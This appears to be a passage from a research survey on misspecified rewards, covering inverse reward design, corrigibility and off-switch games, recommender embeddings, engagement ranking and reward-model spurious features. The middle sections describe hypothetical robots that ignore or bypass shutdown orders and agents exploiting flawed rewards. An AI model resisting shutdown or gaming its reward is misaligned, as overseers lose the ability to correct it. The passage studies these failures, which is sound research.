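*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more natural way for a small error to arise. An agent can pass through a stepping stone to reach a goal worth a large reward M, then spend a long time in an ordinary state that earns little. If the learned reward gives the stepping stone just M/20, staying there forever earns a higher average reward than reaching the goal. A learner with no feature for the goal could easily make this mistake, because every demonstrator passes through the stepping stone.

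*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the concern to any fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. It contrasts an untrained humanoid robot, which falls over harmlessly, with a superintelligent one that rearranges the world to maximise an arbitrary function of its camera images. Under the paper's conditions, making a sufficiently capable agent's objective safe requires a prohibitive amount of information about the designer's wishes. This is a severe demand on preference learning, because each comparison supplies at most one bit.

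Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of agents exploiting flawed rewards are benign, and that designers can usually repair the reward. Their model leaves out such repairs because its objective contains no information about the agent's particular environment. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes. The recommender in the table likewise does the most good if it stops midway.

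One of the two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the robot to hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Any gain in a suitable proxy would then be a gain in utility, but the robot would have to protect things that nobody has told it about. Researchers approximate this remedy by penalising large effects in general. One such method, *attainable utility preservation*, discourages actions that greatly change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals, on the theory that these actions probably affect the person's real goals too. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this method by adjusting the strength of the penalty during use, with a formal guarantee on how often the agent breaks the limit.

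The other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy as the world changes. At each stage, the proxy should include the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the utility gained per unit of resource. At the start of the recommender example, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the original proxy is correct. Midway, all four sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the system.

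Revision works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and moves slowly compared with the person's reactions. If it may waste them, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. Combining revision with protection of the unmentioned attributes leads to the best possible state, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that each is hard to build. Revision also requires that the person be able to add any attribute to the objective when its turn comes. The coffee robot's owner cannot add distance to their body, because the robot has no feature for it.

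### Cautious planning on unseen terrain

A robot could be careful wherever its reward is untested, instead of waiting for someone to revise that reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine a designer whose robot must reach a target across dirt and grass. Her reward favours dirt over grass, but she doesn't think of lava when she writes it. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shorter route.

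Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the one the designer intended. It assumes that she chooses weights θ̃ with probability proportional to

exp(β × the true reward that a robot following θ̃ would earn in the training environment).

This is the noisily rational choice model with reward functions as the options. The training map has no lava, so every lava weight produces the same behaviour there, and the designer's reward function is no evidence for one weight over another. The robot becomes fairly sure about dirt and grass but stays unsure about lava. It then plans for the worst case by scoring each step of a path with the lowest reward that any plausible set of weights gives that step.

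In simulations where lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps, this cautious robot ran into lava far less often than one that took the reward literally. It still avoided lava when, instead of a lava indicator, it saw only 50 raw numbers for each cell, whose typical values depended on the terrain. Both robots did worse when the designer based the reward on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for a target, and the cautious robot had to explain the resulting behaviour with a weighted sum of the raw numbers.

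*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a modern version of the experiment, in which the shortest path to a goal crosses a tile of unknown reward. A planner that uses the average of the plausible rewards values the shortcut at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2, so it takes the shortcut. When the planner subtracts two standard deviations from the average, the shortcut's value drops to 2.7 and the planner takes the detour.

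The drawback of caution is that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point for measuring reward, and they found that results depended on which one they chose.

The limitation is more serious when a feature is missing. The robot can represent the underspecified lava weight, so it can be uncertain about it. The coffee robot has no feature for its owner's body, so it can't have this uncertainty. Every hypothesis it has gives paths A and C the same reward, so the paths also have the same worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that their method needs a hypothesis space containing a reasonable approximation to the true reward.

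Later theory has often kept the assumption that the true reward lies in the learner's class of rewards. For example, *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) makes this assumption even though it allows for an expert whose behaviour the learner cannot reproduce.

### When the learner discounts correction

The owner can always tell the robot to stop. A robot that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to obey, because the order is evidence that its plan is a bad one. Earlier work had proved this for robots with a correct model of the possible rewards. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that the reason can vanish when the model is wrong. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward while still learning what it is.)

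In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error has reversed a sign, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This gives either 2 or 54, both better than 1. An order from the human can change the robot's belief about θ, but no value of θ would make it choose the safe action.

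A faulty robot meets θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases. The loss of 50 in those cases lowers the expected value by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so the robot is not worth switching on, and an off switch does not change this if the robot decides whether to obey it.

Carey's error is a coding mistake, but a missing feature can also reverse the sign of a learned weight. The coffee robot whose owner sat across the table learned a laptop weight of −0.68 when the true weight was 1.

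Another of Carey's examples is even closer to a missing feature. In a proposed safeguard, the robot obeys for a trial period and then acts independently only if it has predicted the human's orders well. Suppose the robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always chooses the good one, so the robot predicts perfectly and passes the trial, but it then performs the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore orders to shut down.

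The simplest repair is to hard-code obedience to the off switch. In Carey's game, the human can then order the safe action and follow it with a shutdown order. This stops a faulty robot and leaves an expected gain of 0.9. But a faulty robot will bypass the situation in which the switch works if it can. Rewarding shutdown makes even a sound robot switch itself off. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would lose by shutting down works if the bypass leaves the robot worse off, but fails if the bypass leaves it slightly better off.

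Carey chose the payoffs to make the danger clear. If the risky action could lose only 10 instead of 50, the same game would have an expected value of about 0.95, and the robot would be worth using despite its fault. A defender of value learning could also reply that the robot should have considered that the sign might be reversed. Carey answers that the robot would then need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and thinks it is feasible to design a value-learning system with no incentive to disable that module.

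*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a broader criticism. It grants that systems of this kind handle uncertainty better than others, but points out that they still optimise against a fixed model of human preferences, and that their uncertainty is contained within that model. If some human values cannot be measured on a common scale, there is no true utility function for the system to find, and every hypothesis space would be misspecified, however many features it had.

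Correction can also fail when the hypothesis space is complete. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an action that is optimal under both the person's real goal and a rival goal. Suppose it is the only best action for the real goal and one of two best actions for the rival. If the robot considered the goals equally likely beforehand, seeing a perfectly rational person take the action raises the probability it gives the real goal only to two thirds. The remaining doubt comes from the overlap between the goals, so a more reliable person would not reduce it.

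*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to make obedience independent of the learned reward. It gives the system a small set of fixed objectives, including truthfulness and keeping the off switch working, and proves that they guarantee obedience in a version of the off-switch problem where human and machine each see only part of the situation. The off-switch objective depends on a variable that is 1 when the switch works and 0 when it does not. That variable is itself a feature that the designer must define correctly in advance.

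## What errors follow in recommender systems?

A film service can write its features by hand, as the designer of the coffee robot did. A *content-based* recommender describes each film by attributes such as genre, length and release year, and learns from a viewer's choices how much each attribute matters to them. If the viewer cares about something else, such as whether the plot makes sense, the recommender makes the same errors as the coffee robot does when its owner wants coffee kept away from their body.

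Many services learn the features from behaviour instead. *Collaborative filtering* predicts what one person will like from the records of people with similar tastes. In its standard form, *matrix factorisation*, the service gives every item a list of d numbers, v, and every user a list of d numbers, u. It then adjusts both until the score

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

fits the ratings or clicks on record. These lists are *embeddings*, and d is their *dimension*. The formula is the weighted sum θ · Φ again, with the item's embedding as the features and the user's as the reward weights, except that nobody chose the features and they have no names. As Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, point out, many neural recommenders also end in this product, because fast search methods can find the highest-scoring items in a huge catalogue.

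When a recommender system learns its features, the designer doesn't have to think of them all. But the learned embeddings have far fewer dimensions than there are items, so they keep mainly the patterns that reduce prediction error across the whole population.

### Favourites that cannot share the top of the list

*The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (Guo, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four items in two dimensions. The items, with invented labels, are a musical at (2, 4), a comedy at (−2, 2), a horror film at (−3, −1) and a western at (3, −3). The table shows each item's score for four viewers.

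| Viewer's vector | Musical | Comedy | Horror | Western | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 4 | 2 | −1 | −3 | Musical, comedy |
| (−2, 1) | 0 | 6 | 5 | −9 | Comedy, horror |
| (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 | 5 | 3 | Horror, western |
| (1, 0) | 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | Western, musical |

Every film is some viewer's first choice, but no viewer can have the musical and the horror film as their top two. Call the viewer's vector (a, b). The musical beats the comedy only if 2a + b is positive, and the horror film beats it only if a + 3b is negative. Both conditions hold only when a is positive and b is negative. The western then outranks the horror film, because it scores 6a − 2b more. The comedy and the western can't be the top two either.

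Suppose a viewer rates the musical and the horror film +1 and the comedy and the western −1. The viewer vector with the smallest squared error is about (−0.07, 0.13). It gives the comedy a score of 0.39, the musical 0.38, the horror film 0.07 and the western −0.59, so the service ranks the comedy first even though the viewer rated it −1. More ratings would change the viewer's vector, but no vector would produce the right list. The viewer's ratings also have little effect on the films' vectors, which the service fits to everybody's ratings.

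The four films have different features, unlike the coffee robot's paths A and C, so strictly speaking no feature is missing. The service gets the ranking wrong only because it scores films with a single weighted sum. A third coordinate, +1 for the musical and the horror film and −1 for the other two, would fix this. But if few people like that combination, learning the coordinate hardly reduces the average error, and the service will probably use its limited dimensions for something else.

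Guo and colleagues propose a more flexible method that gives each user several vectors and scores an item by whichever vector rates it highest. With the vectors (1, 2) and (−3, −1), the viewer's scores are 10 for the musical, 10 for the horror film, 4 for the comedy and −3 for the western. The researchers prove that every combination of items can fill the list if each item can come first for some vector and the user has at least as many vectors as the list has places.

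They also measured how often the restriction arises with one vector per user. They trained a standard model on nine million ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and examined the 400 most popular films. Of the 79,800 possible pairs, only 8.1 per cent were the top two for any of the 69,878 users. The most similar films appeared together almost 100 times as often as the least similar. Some of this may reflect taste, since nobody knows which pairs these users would have chosen. But for each pair, the researchers also constructed a user vector meant to favour those two films alone, and for most pairs it failed. Their construction was approximate, so it may have missed vectors that would have worked.

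In a simulation with known preferences, the users who lost most were the fifth who liked a minority topic and one of four majority topics equally. If recommendations had been based on their true preferences, about 45 per cent would have come from the minority topic. The trained model took over 99 per cent from it, and never showed these users a pair from two different topics. Guo and colleagues call this stereotyping, because the majority's dislike of the minority topic determines what minority users can see.

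### Why few dimensions favour popular items

With one dimension, every user gets either one ranking or its reverse. Ohsaka and Togashi prove that n items in d dimensions allow at most n^min(K, 2d) different lists of K recommendations. Four items in a plane allow at most 12 of the 24 possible orders. With 1,000 films and two dimensions, at most 10¹² of the roughly 10³⁰ possible top-ten lists can occur.

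The bound counts lists but doesn't identify which ones are lost or whether anyone wants them. For top-ten lists, it excludes nothing once there are five or more dimensions, and real services use dozens or hundreds. Another of the paper's theorems comes closer to explaining what happens in practice. Suppose most users rank a group of popular films above a group of obscure ones. The score of an average of vectors is the average of their scores, so any film whose vector lies between those of the popular films must also rank above all the obscure ones for those users. The full region where this happens is larger, and it grows as the service adds popular or obscure films. If one of those users prefers an obscure film to a film in this region, the recommender cannot represent that preference.

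Ohsaka and Togashi trained models of different sizes on films, songs and product reviews. The smallest models recommended popular items the most. In some pairs of models, the two were almost equally accurate, but one recommended substantially more of the catalogue than the other. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reasonably choose the smaller model because it needs less computing power.

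The gap grows once a service learns from its own recommendations. The researchers started with half of each user's recorded feedback, had a model recommend 50 items to each user, added the recommendations that users were known to like, and retrained the model. Models with 64 dimensions gathered data about only a small share of the items, so they had little chance to learn about the rest. On the film data, models with 128 and 256 dimensions did worse than the 64-dimensional model in the first round but better afterwards. A standard academic test covers only the first round, so it would have favoured the 64-dimensional model.

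### How many dimensions are enough?

Search engines often use the same product, with a vector for the query in place of the user's. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many dimensions the vectors need if every possible set of k documents out of n must be the result of some query. They also required the k documents to score at least 2γ above all others, a margin that keeps small errors from changing the result.

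The proof compares volumes. All vectors have length 1. Two queries that return different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, because each has to prefer a document that the other rejects. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. This gives

number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the bound requires at least 12 dimensions for pairs and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

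To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT, which contains 50,000 short profiles of invented people and what they like, with 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?". Each question has two people as its right answers, and across all the questions these pairs cover nearly every possible pair among 46 of the people. A smaller version contains only those 46 profiles. The table shows the share of right answers each system found.

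| System | 46 profiles, top 2 | 50,000 profiles, top 2 | 50,000 profiles, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever (one vector) | 54.3% | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Embeddings (one vector) | 33.7% | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 Embedding (one vector) | 19.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (several vectors) | 83.5% | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| BM25 (word matching) | 97.8% | 85.7% | 93.6% |

BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the query, which is equivalent to using a vector with one dimension for every word. This works well on LIMIT, but when the researchers replaced the liked things with synonyms, BM25's score fell by nearly 90 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered every question correctly when given the 46 profiles and all the questions together. Such models don't have to compress a document into a vector before they receive the query, but they must process every candidate,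 so search engines normally use them only to reorder a short list.

The scores don't show that the embeddings had too few dimensions. Weller and colleagues fitted all the pairs of 46 documents into 12 dimensions by adjusting the vectors directly, with the answers known, and the models in the table had thousands of dimensions. Several replies in 2026 pursued this point. In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) observed that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to return any k documents from a collection of any size, so five are enough for pairs. Wang, Yin and colleagues also found, in *R²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, that the required dimension grows with k and not with the number of documents.

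These results allow the margin to be tiny. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, analysed a construction with 2k + 1 dimensions. For pairs of 46 documents, their formula guarantees a margin of only about one hundred-millionth, which rounding would erase. They also proved that a dimension of order k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for the largest possible margin. A much bigger catalogue (n) therefore needs only slightly longer vectors, while a longer list of favourites (k) needs them to grow almost in proportion.

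*Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) considers embeddings fitted to judgements that one item is more like a second than a third. Some sets of judgements fit perfectly in D dimensions, but when the number of dimensions falls below a certain fraction of D, the guaranteed accuracy is no better than with a single dimension.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the two possible causes of failure. They kept the document vectors of existing models fixed and used the right answers to search for the best vector for each query. These vectors retrieved at least 95 per cent of the right documents on nearly all of 20 datasets. The trained networks that turn queries into vectors rarely retrieved more than half for new queries, even after extra training. On the LIMIT dataset, a Qwen3 model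 learned its training questions perfectly but retrieved only 6.8 per cent of the answers to new ones, while a model with several vectors per text retrieved 99.8 per cent.

The researchers also constructed a task that a small network can solve perfectly but that learners using only aggregate statistics of the data cannot learn in a feasible number of steps. They call the task contrived and say better training might close some of the gap they measured. Guo and colleagues had seen something similar in simulations of recommender systems. Raising the dimension as far as 128 reduced prediction errors, and suitable user vectors existed for most pairs, but models trained in the standard way still did not recommend a wider range of pairs.

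So adding dimensions may not remove the errors, and dimension isn't the only reason to use several vectors. A system with several vectors can match each part of a query to the most similar part of a document, which Wikum and colleagues suggest may explain its success on new questions. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) addresses a question that earlier work had left open, whether one vector could do as well if it contained as many numbers as all the separate vectors together. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves that some ranking tasks need exponentially long single vectors but only moderately sized sets of vectors. Some developers fit low-rank models of personal taste to comparisons of language model answers, and these models use the same product of two vectors.

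### What the clicks leave out

Suppose the same people watch two videos to the end, and most of them later regret watching one. The two videos have identical viewing records, just as paths A and C have identical features, so more dimensions or more vectors per user would not help the system distinguish them. Regret is a missing feature in the strict sense, and so is usefulness if the service records only what people watch.

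Researchers have to ask people to find out how much this matters. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited the ranking Twitter used to maximise engagement, such as clicks, likes and replies. They collected each user's ranked feed and a feed of the newest tweets at the same time. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) contrasts this design with audits by automated accounts, which don't reflect a real user's tastes. The engagement ranking showed more emotionally charged tweets and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political tweets the ranking selected.

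*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a later study of young adults' news feeds, found an even wider gap. Feeds based on participants' stated preferences had less in common with the engagement-maximising feed than a random ordering did. The difference was greatest at the top, where the engagement feed gave less priority to credible sources. The feeds necessarily converged further down because they all drew on the same limited pool of posts.

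The studies differ on what would happen if platforms ranked by stated preference. Milli and colleagues found less anger and hostility, but also a possible shift towards posts that users already agreed with. The young adults' own feeds contained about as many opposing views as the engagement feed, and participants said they wanted a variety of views. Stated preferences are also imperfect evidence, because people may describe the reader they would like to be. A late-night click and a considered answer may both be sincere, but if a service records only the click, the click has to stand for the whole preference.

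### A "no" without a reason

Most feedback buttons let viewers object to a video but do not record why. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit, tested the buttons YouTube then offered. *Does This Button Work?*, Mozilla's study, draws on data from 22,722 volunteers and covers almost 568 million videos. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos. Pressing it sent YouTube a different signal depending on the volunteer's group, and sent nothing for a control group, according to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, a news report on the study.

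Engadget reported how many unwanted recommendations each signal prevented:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The most effective button, which blocks a channel, was also the most specific. The service already records the channel, so it can act on that objection directly. A "dislike" could be about the subject, the presenter, the tone, the length or a misleading title, and the service has to attribute it across whatever features it has. Blocking a channel doesn't give the viewer's reason either, and a viewer who is tired of a subject will still find it on other channels. Some later designs let viewers name the attribute they object to.

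But the same figures would appear if YouTube understood the objections well but gave them little weight. The company rejected Mozilla's criticism, saying the method ignored how the controls actually work. People in Mozilla's survey of more than 2,700 participants, and in its interviews, described trying one button after another without knowing what each would change. Lodewick (2022), in *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button doesn’t stop you from seeing videos you don’t want*, notes that many people assume a dislike button affects what they see later.

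### A limited model or a different objective?

A service may rank a video highly because it cannot represent what the viewer wants, or because it is optimizing for something else. Suppose a service asks viewers about regret and predicts it accurately. It expects a viewer to watch one video for 12 minutes with a 60 per cent chance of regret, and another for 8 minutes with a 10 per cent chance. If the service ranks by viewing time, it puts the first video higher. If it subtracts 10 minutes multiplied by the chance of regret, the scores become 6 and 7, and it puts the second higher. Both rankings use the same features and differ only in the objective the company chose.

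Engineers inside the company can tell these causes apart by keeping the features and the form of the score fixed and searching for a user vector that produces the list a viewer says they want. Guo and colleagues did this for pairs of films, and Wikum and colleagues did it for queries. If no such vector exists, the model is too limited, and several vectors per user may help. If one exists but training doesn't find it, the engineers need better training or different data. If the system already predicts what viewers want but ranks by something else, as in the regret example, better embeddings may only improve its ranking on the wrong objective.

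The causes can also occur together. Milli and colleagues explored ranking by stated preference, which requires a platform to ask people new questions and act on the answers. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example, community well-being suffers equally whether the company could not measure it or chose to leave it out. An outside audit such as Mozilla's records which videos appear after a viewer objects, but that record alone does not show whether YouTube lacked the relevant feature or gave it too little weight.

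## Do learned features remove the limit?

The coffee robot's designer could drop the feature list and train a neural network on everything the sensors record. If the record includes the owner's position, the network can compute distance to the owner's body and give paths A and C different rewards. The hypothesis space then contains the owner's preferences, but it also contains many other reward functions that the feedback has to rule out.

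Researchers tried intermediate steps first. According to Bobu and colleagues (2022), Levine and colleagues (2010) built new features by joining simple hand-made ones with a logical "and". This worked well in small discrete worlds, but it still needed the hand-made parts. Choi and Kim (2013) inferred features and reward weights together from demonstrations. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) added learned nonlinear features to a linear reward, using comparisons. Merker and colleagues (2026) still start from a candidate set of features, which a designer, a learning method or a language model can supply.

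### Many rewards fit the same feedback

Bobu and colleagues describe a person who demonstrates keeping a cup away from a laptop. The same demonstration also fits a person who always holds cups upright or one who likes curved paths. A robot with only three features may be unable to represent a liking for curves, so it never has to rule out that explanation, but a network that learns its own features does.

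The earlier owner, who gives weight 1 to distance from the laptop and weight 2 to distance from their own body, shows the difference. Suppose this owner sits beside the laptop throughout training, so that one path in each pair is always better on both distances. That path wins by 1 + 2 = 3. A network could find the true weights, but two other pairs of weights fit just as well:

| Laptop weight | Body weight | Picks the path farther from both | Picks the path farther from the laptop but nearer the owner |
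|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 27% |
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

Any two weights that add up to 3 fit the comparisons equally well. More comparisons from the same chair can't show which pair is right, because the pairs' predictions differ only when the owner moves.

The network still has an advantage over the robot with a missing feature. That robot would ignore its owner's body whatever data it received, while the network needs only some comparisons made with the owner sitting elsewhere. The network can represent the right reward, but the feedback doesn't distinguish it from other rewards. This is a problem of *identification* rather than representation, and varied data can solve it if somebody knows what to vary.

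### High test accuracy and bad behaviour

*Causal confusion* occurs when a learner relies on something that merely accompanies the real cause. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent trained on this game can learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in three simulated tasks where a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person with a spoon, or scratches an itch on a person's arm. They generated good and bad trajectories by mixing random actions into an expert's behaviour, and labelled 52,326 pairs using the known true reward for each task. They then trained a network on the labels, whose inputs included all the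 information it needed, and trained a robot to maximise the network's reward.

| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new pairs | Success of a robot trained on the learned reward | Success of a robot trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward scored the failing robot above the successful one, so poor optimization does not explain these failures. For reaching, the failing robot scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4.

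In the feeding task, almost every training trajectory approached the mouth from the front. The signed distance between spoon and mouth, which is positive in front of the face and negative behind it, therefore predicted the labels about as well as the absolute distance. Minimising the signed distance doesn't stop the spoon at the mouth, so the robot carried it towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was associated with slightly higher reward in the training data. The robot folded its arm and spun at speeds far outside that data, where a slight bonus for speed added up to a large reward.

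Test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test pairs resembled the training pairs. When the researchers added noise to the labels, some rewards with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than others trained on less data, which had 98.5 per cent accuracy. Larger networks did not reliably help either.

Removing irrelevant inputs helped in the reaching task, where performance improved almost in step with the number removed. But somebody has to know which inputs are irrelevant, so this again relies on the designer's list. Removing them helped little in the feeding task, where the misleading input was relevant. The scratching task failed even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no irrelevant inputs. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers added a hand-made feature that recorded whether a scratch had taken place. The network already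 had the inputs needed to compute that feature but had not learned to do so.

The researchers trained these small networks on artificial labels collected once, in advance. A person who saw the spoon go behind the patient's head would reject that trajectory, and the new comparison would be evidence against the signed distance. Tien and colleagues consider repeatedly asking people for comparisons a promising remedy, but they explored it only briefly.

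### Inputs that nobody recorded

In another version of the feeding task, the researchers hid the food from the network. Success fell from 97 per cent to 4 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A robot trained on the true reward with the same restricted view still succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so the robot did not need to sense the food to feed a person well. But without that information, the network could not learn why one trajectory was better than another, and it put more weight on a joint angle and two components of the robot's action, none of which affected the true reward. Unintended learning therefore also occurred in a network that had no feature list from a designer.

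A different network would not help, just as no function of the coffee robot's three features could separate paths A and C. If the robot has no thermometer and its owner worries only about hot drinks, no network can directly distinguish hot coffee from iced coffee. A network may learn to use a proxy, such as the time since the kettle boiled, but the proxy will give the wrong answer whenever someone boils the kettle and then pours an iced coffee.

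### Suppressing one spurious feature

Reward models for language models take the whole answer as input, so everything in the text is available to them. But they also learn *spurious features*, which correlate with quality in the training data without contributing to it. Length is the best-known example, and developers often correct for it by subtracting a length penalty from the reward.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that such a correction can push a model towards a different spurious feature. They trained a language model with three billion parameters against an existing reward model, with and without a penalty for each token, or piece of a word. The strongest penalty had these effects:

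| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline. It is unclear from these runs how much of the decline came from the reward model's bonus for confidence and how much came from brevity itself, which leaves less room for hedging.

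The mechanism follows from the way this kind of training works. It rewards good answers but also penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. The ideal result gives each answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/κ),

where π₀ is the starting model and κ sets the strength of the second penalty. Suppose that length and confidence both follow bell curves with variance 1 in the starting model's answers, with correlation r between them. Let the reward give them weights a and b, and otherwise depend only on things unrelated to either. Training then raises average confidence by (b + ra)/κ.

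When a = b = κ = 1 and r = −0.5, as might happen if long answers tend to hedge, training raises confidence by 0.5. If a developer removes the length bonus by setting a to 0, training raises confidence by 1, even though confidence's own weight has not changed, because the length bonus had been lowering confidence. If r were +0.5 instead, removing the bonus would reduce the rise from 1.5 to 1, and if r were 0, it would not change the rise.

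The effect of a correction thus depends on the language model being trained. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally. They show that with the same reward model, correction and test answers, changing only the starting model can make the correction succeed, shift the bias elsewhere or overshoot. Every score computed on the test answers stays the same across these outcomes, even a score that uses the true reward. Measuring the true reward and the other spurious features in the trained model's own answers does distinguish them. The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough of this evidence to certify success. Even a developer who took all these measurements would be checking only the features that somebody had thought to measure.

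### A learned feature set, once frozen

A single reward model averages over people who disagree. To serve individuals, developers can let a network learn features from many people's comparisons and then fit a few weights for each person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the reward that user h assigns to answer y to question x as

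r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y).

During training, the network learns the d features in φ together with every rater's weights. For a new user, the features stay frozen and only w_h changes, which makes it possible to learn from a few dozen comparisons. But the user can teach only preferences that the frozen features can express, as was true of the coffee robot's three features.

The researchers tested the method on artificial users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its share of adverbs. The network had to learn its own features from the comparisons. With 32 of them, it predicted the choices of 500 new users as follows:

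| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

An ordinary reward model, the same for everybody, reached 62.6 per cent accuracy. When the researchers used ten comparisons to fit personal weights to the model's 1,024 internal features, accuracy rose only to 62.9 per cent. They conclude that training which ignores who made each choice doesn't produce features that capture how people differ. But ten comparisons are very few for fitting 1,024 weights, so part of the shortfall may come from lack of data.

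The number of learned features mattered most when raters disagreed. With 32 or more features, accuracy hardly fell as the population became more diverse, although 13 properties determined every choice. With a very large number of features, however, the network could give each rater a separate reward and learn nothing that applies to new raters.

Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound on how far a model's average error in the population can differ from its error on the training data. With m raters, n comparisons from each and a large m, the bound is close to

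√(2 ln(2/δ) × (V_within/n + V_between)/m),

and it holds with probability 1 − δ. V_within measures how much the error varies from one comparison to the next for the same person, and V_between how much the average error varies between people. More comparisons from the same raters shrink only the first term. For a fixed total, the bound is lowest with one comparison from each of as many raters as possible.

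Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use almost the same model. They take a frozen list of 4,096 numbers, e(x, y), from an existing reward model and learn a matrix A that turns it into B basic rewards. User i's reward is then

p_i(x, y) = w_i · A e(x, y),

where the weights in w_i cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The table compares LoRe with a single shared reward model. The first dataset has artificial users, and the other two record real people's choices.

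| Dataset | Shared model, new users | LoRe, training users | LoRe, new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 86.4% | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 64.3% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, conversations with chatbots | 61.0% | 71.0% | 71.0% |

The PRISM result is impressive because each person gave fewer than four comparisons on average. PAL, another personalized model, matched LoRe on PRISM's training users but fell to 59 per cent on new ones.

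LoRe has a further limit because each user's reward is a weighted average of the B basic rewards. If all of them rank one answer above another, no choice of weights can represent a user with the opposite preference. Barreto and colleagues allow negative weights, so a user's weights can reverse a feature. Bose and colleagues chose B, between 2 and 50, by checking predictions on held-out data, which favours an extra basic reward only if it improves predictions for the people in the data.

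It is harder to tell how these models treat people unlike their raters, because most "new" users in the tests come from the same population as the old ones. Every artificial user in PersonalLLM is a blend of the same ten reward models, and the PRISM researchers' participants were divided at random into old and new users. Barreto and colleagues trained on one population and tested on another, where the probability of liking each property was different. Their model's accuracy fell much less than the ordinary model's, but both populations cared about the same 13 properties.

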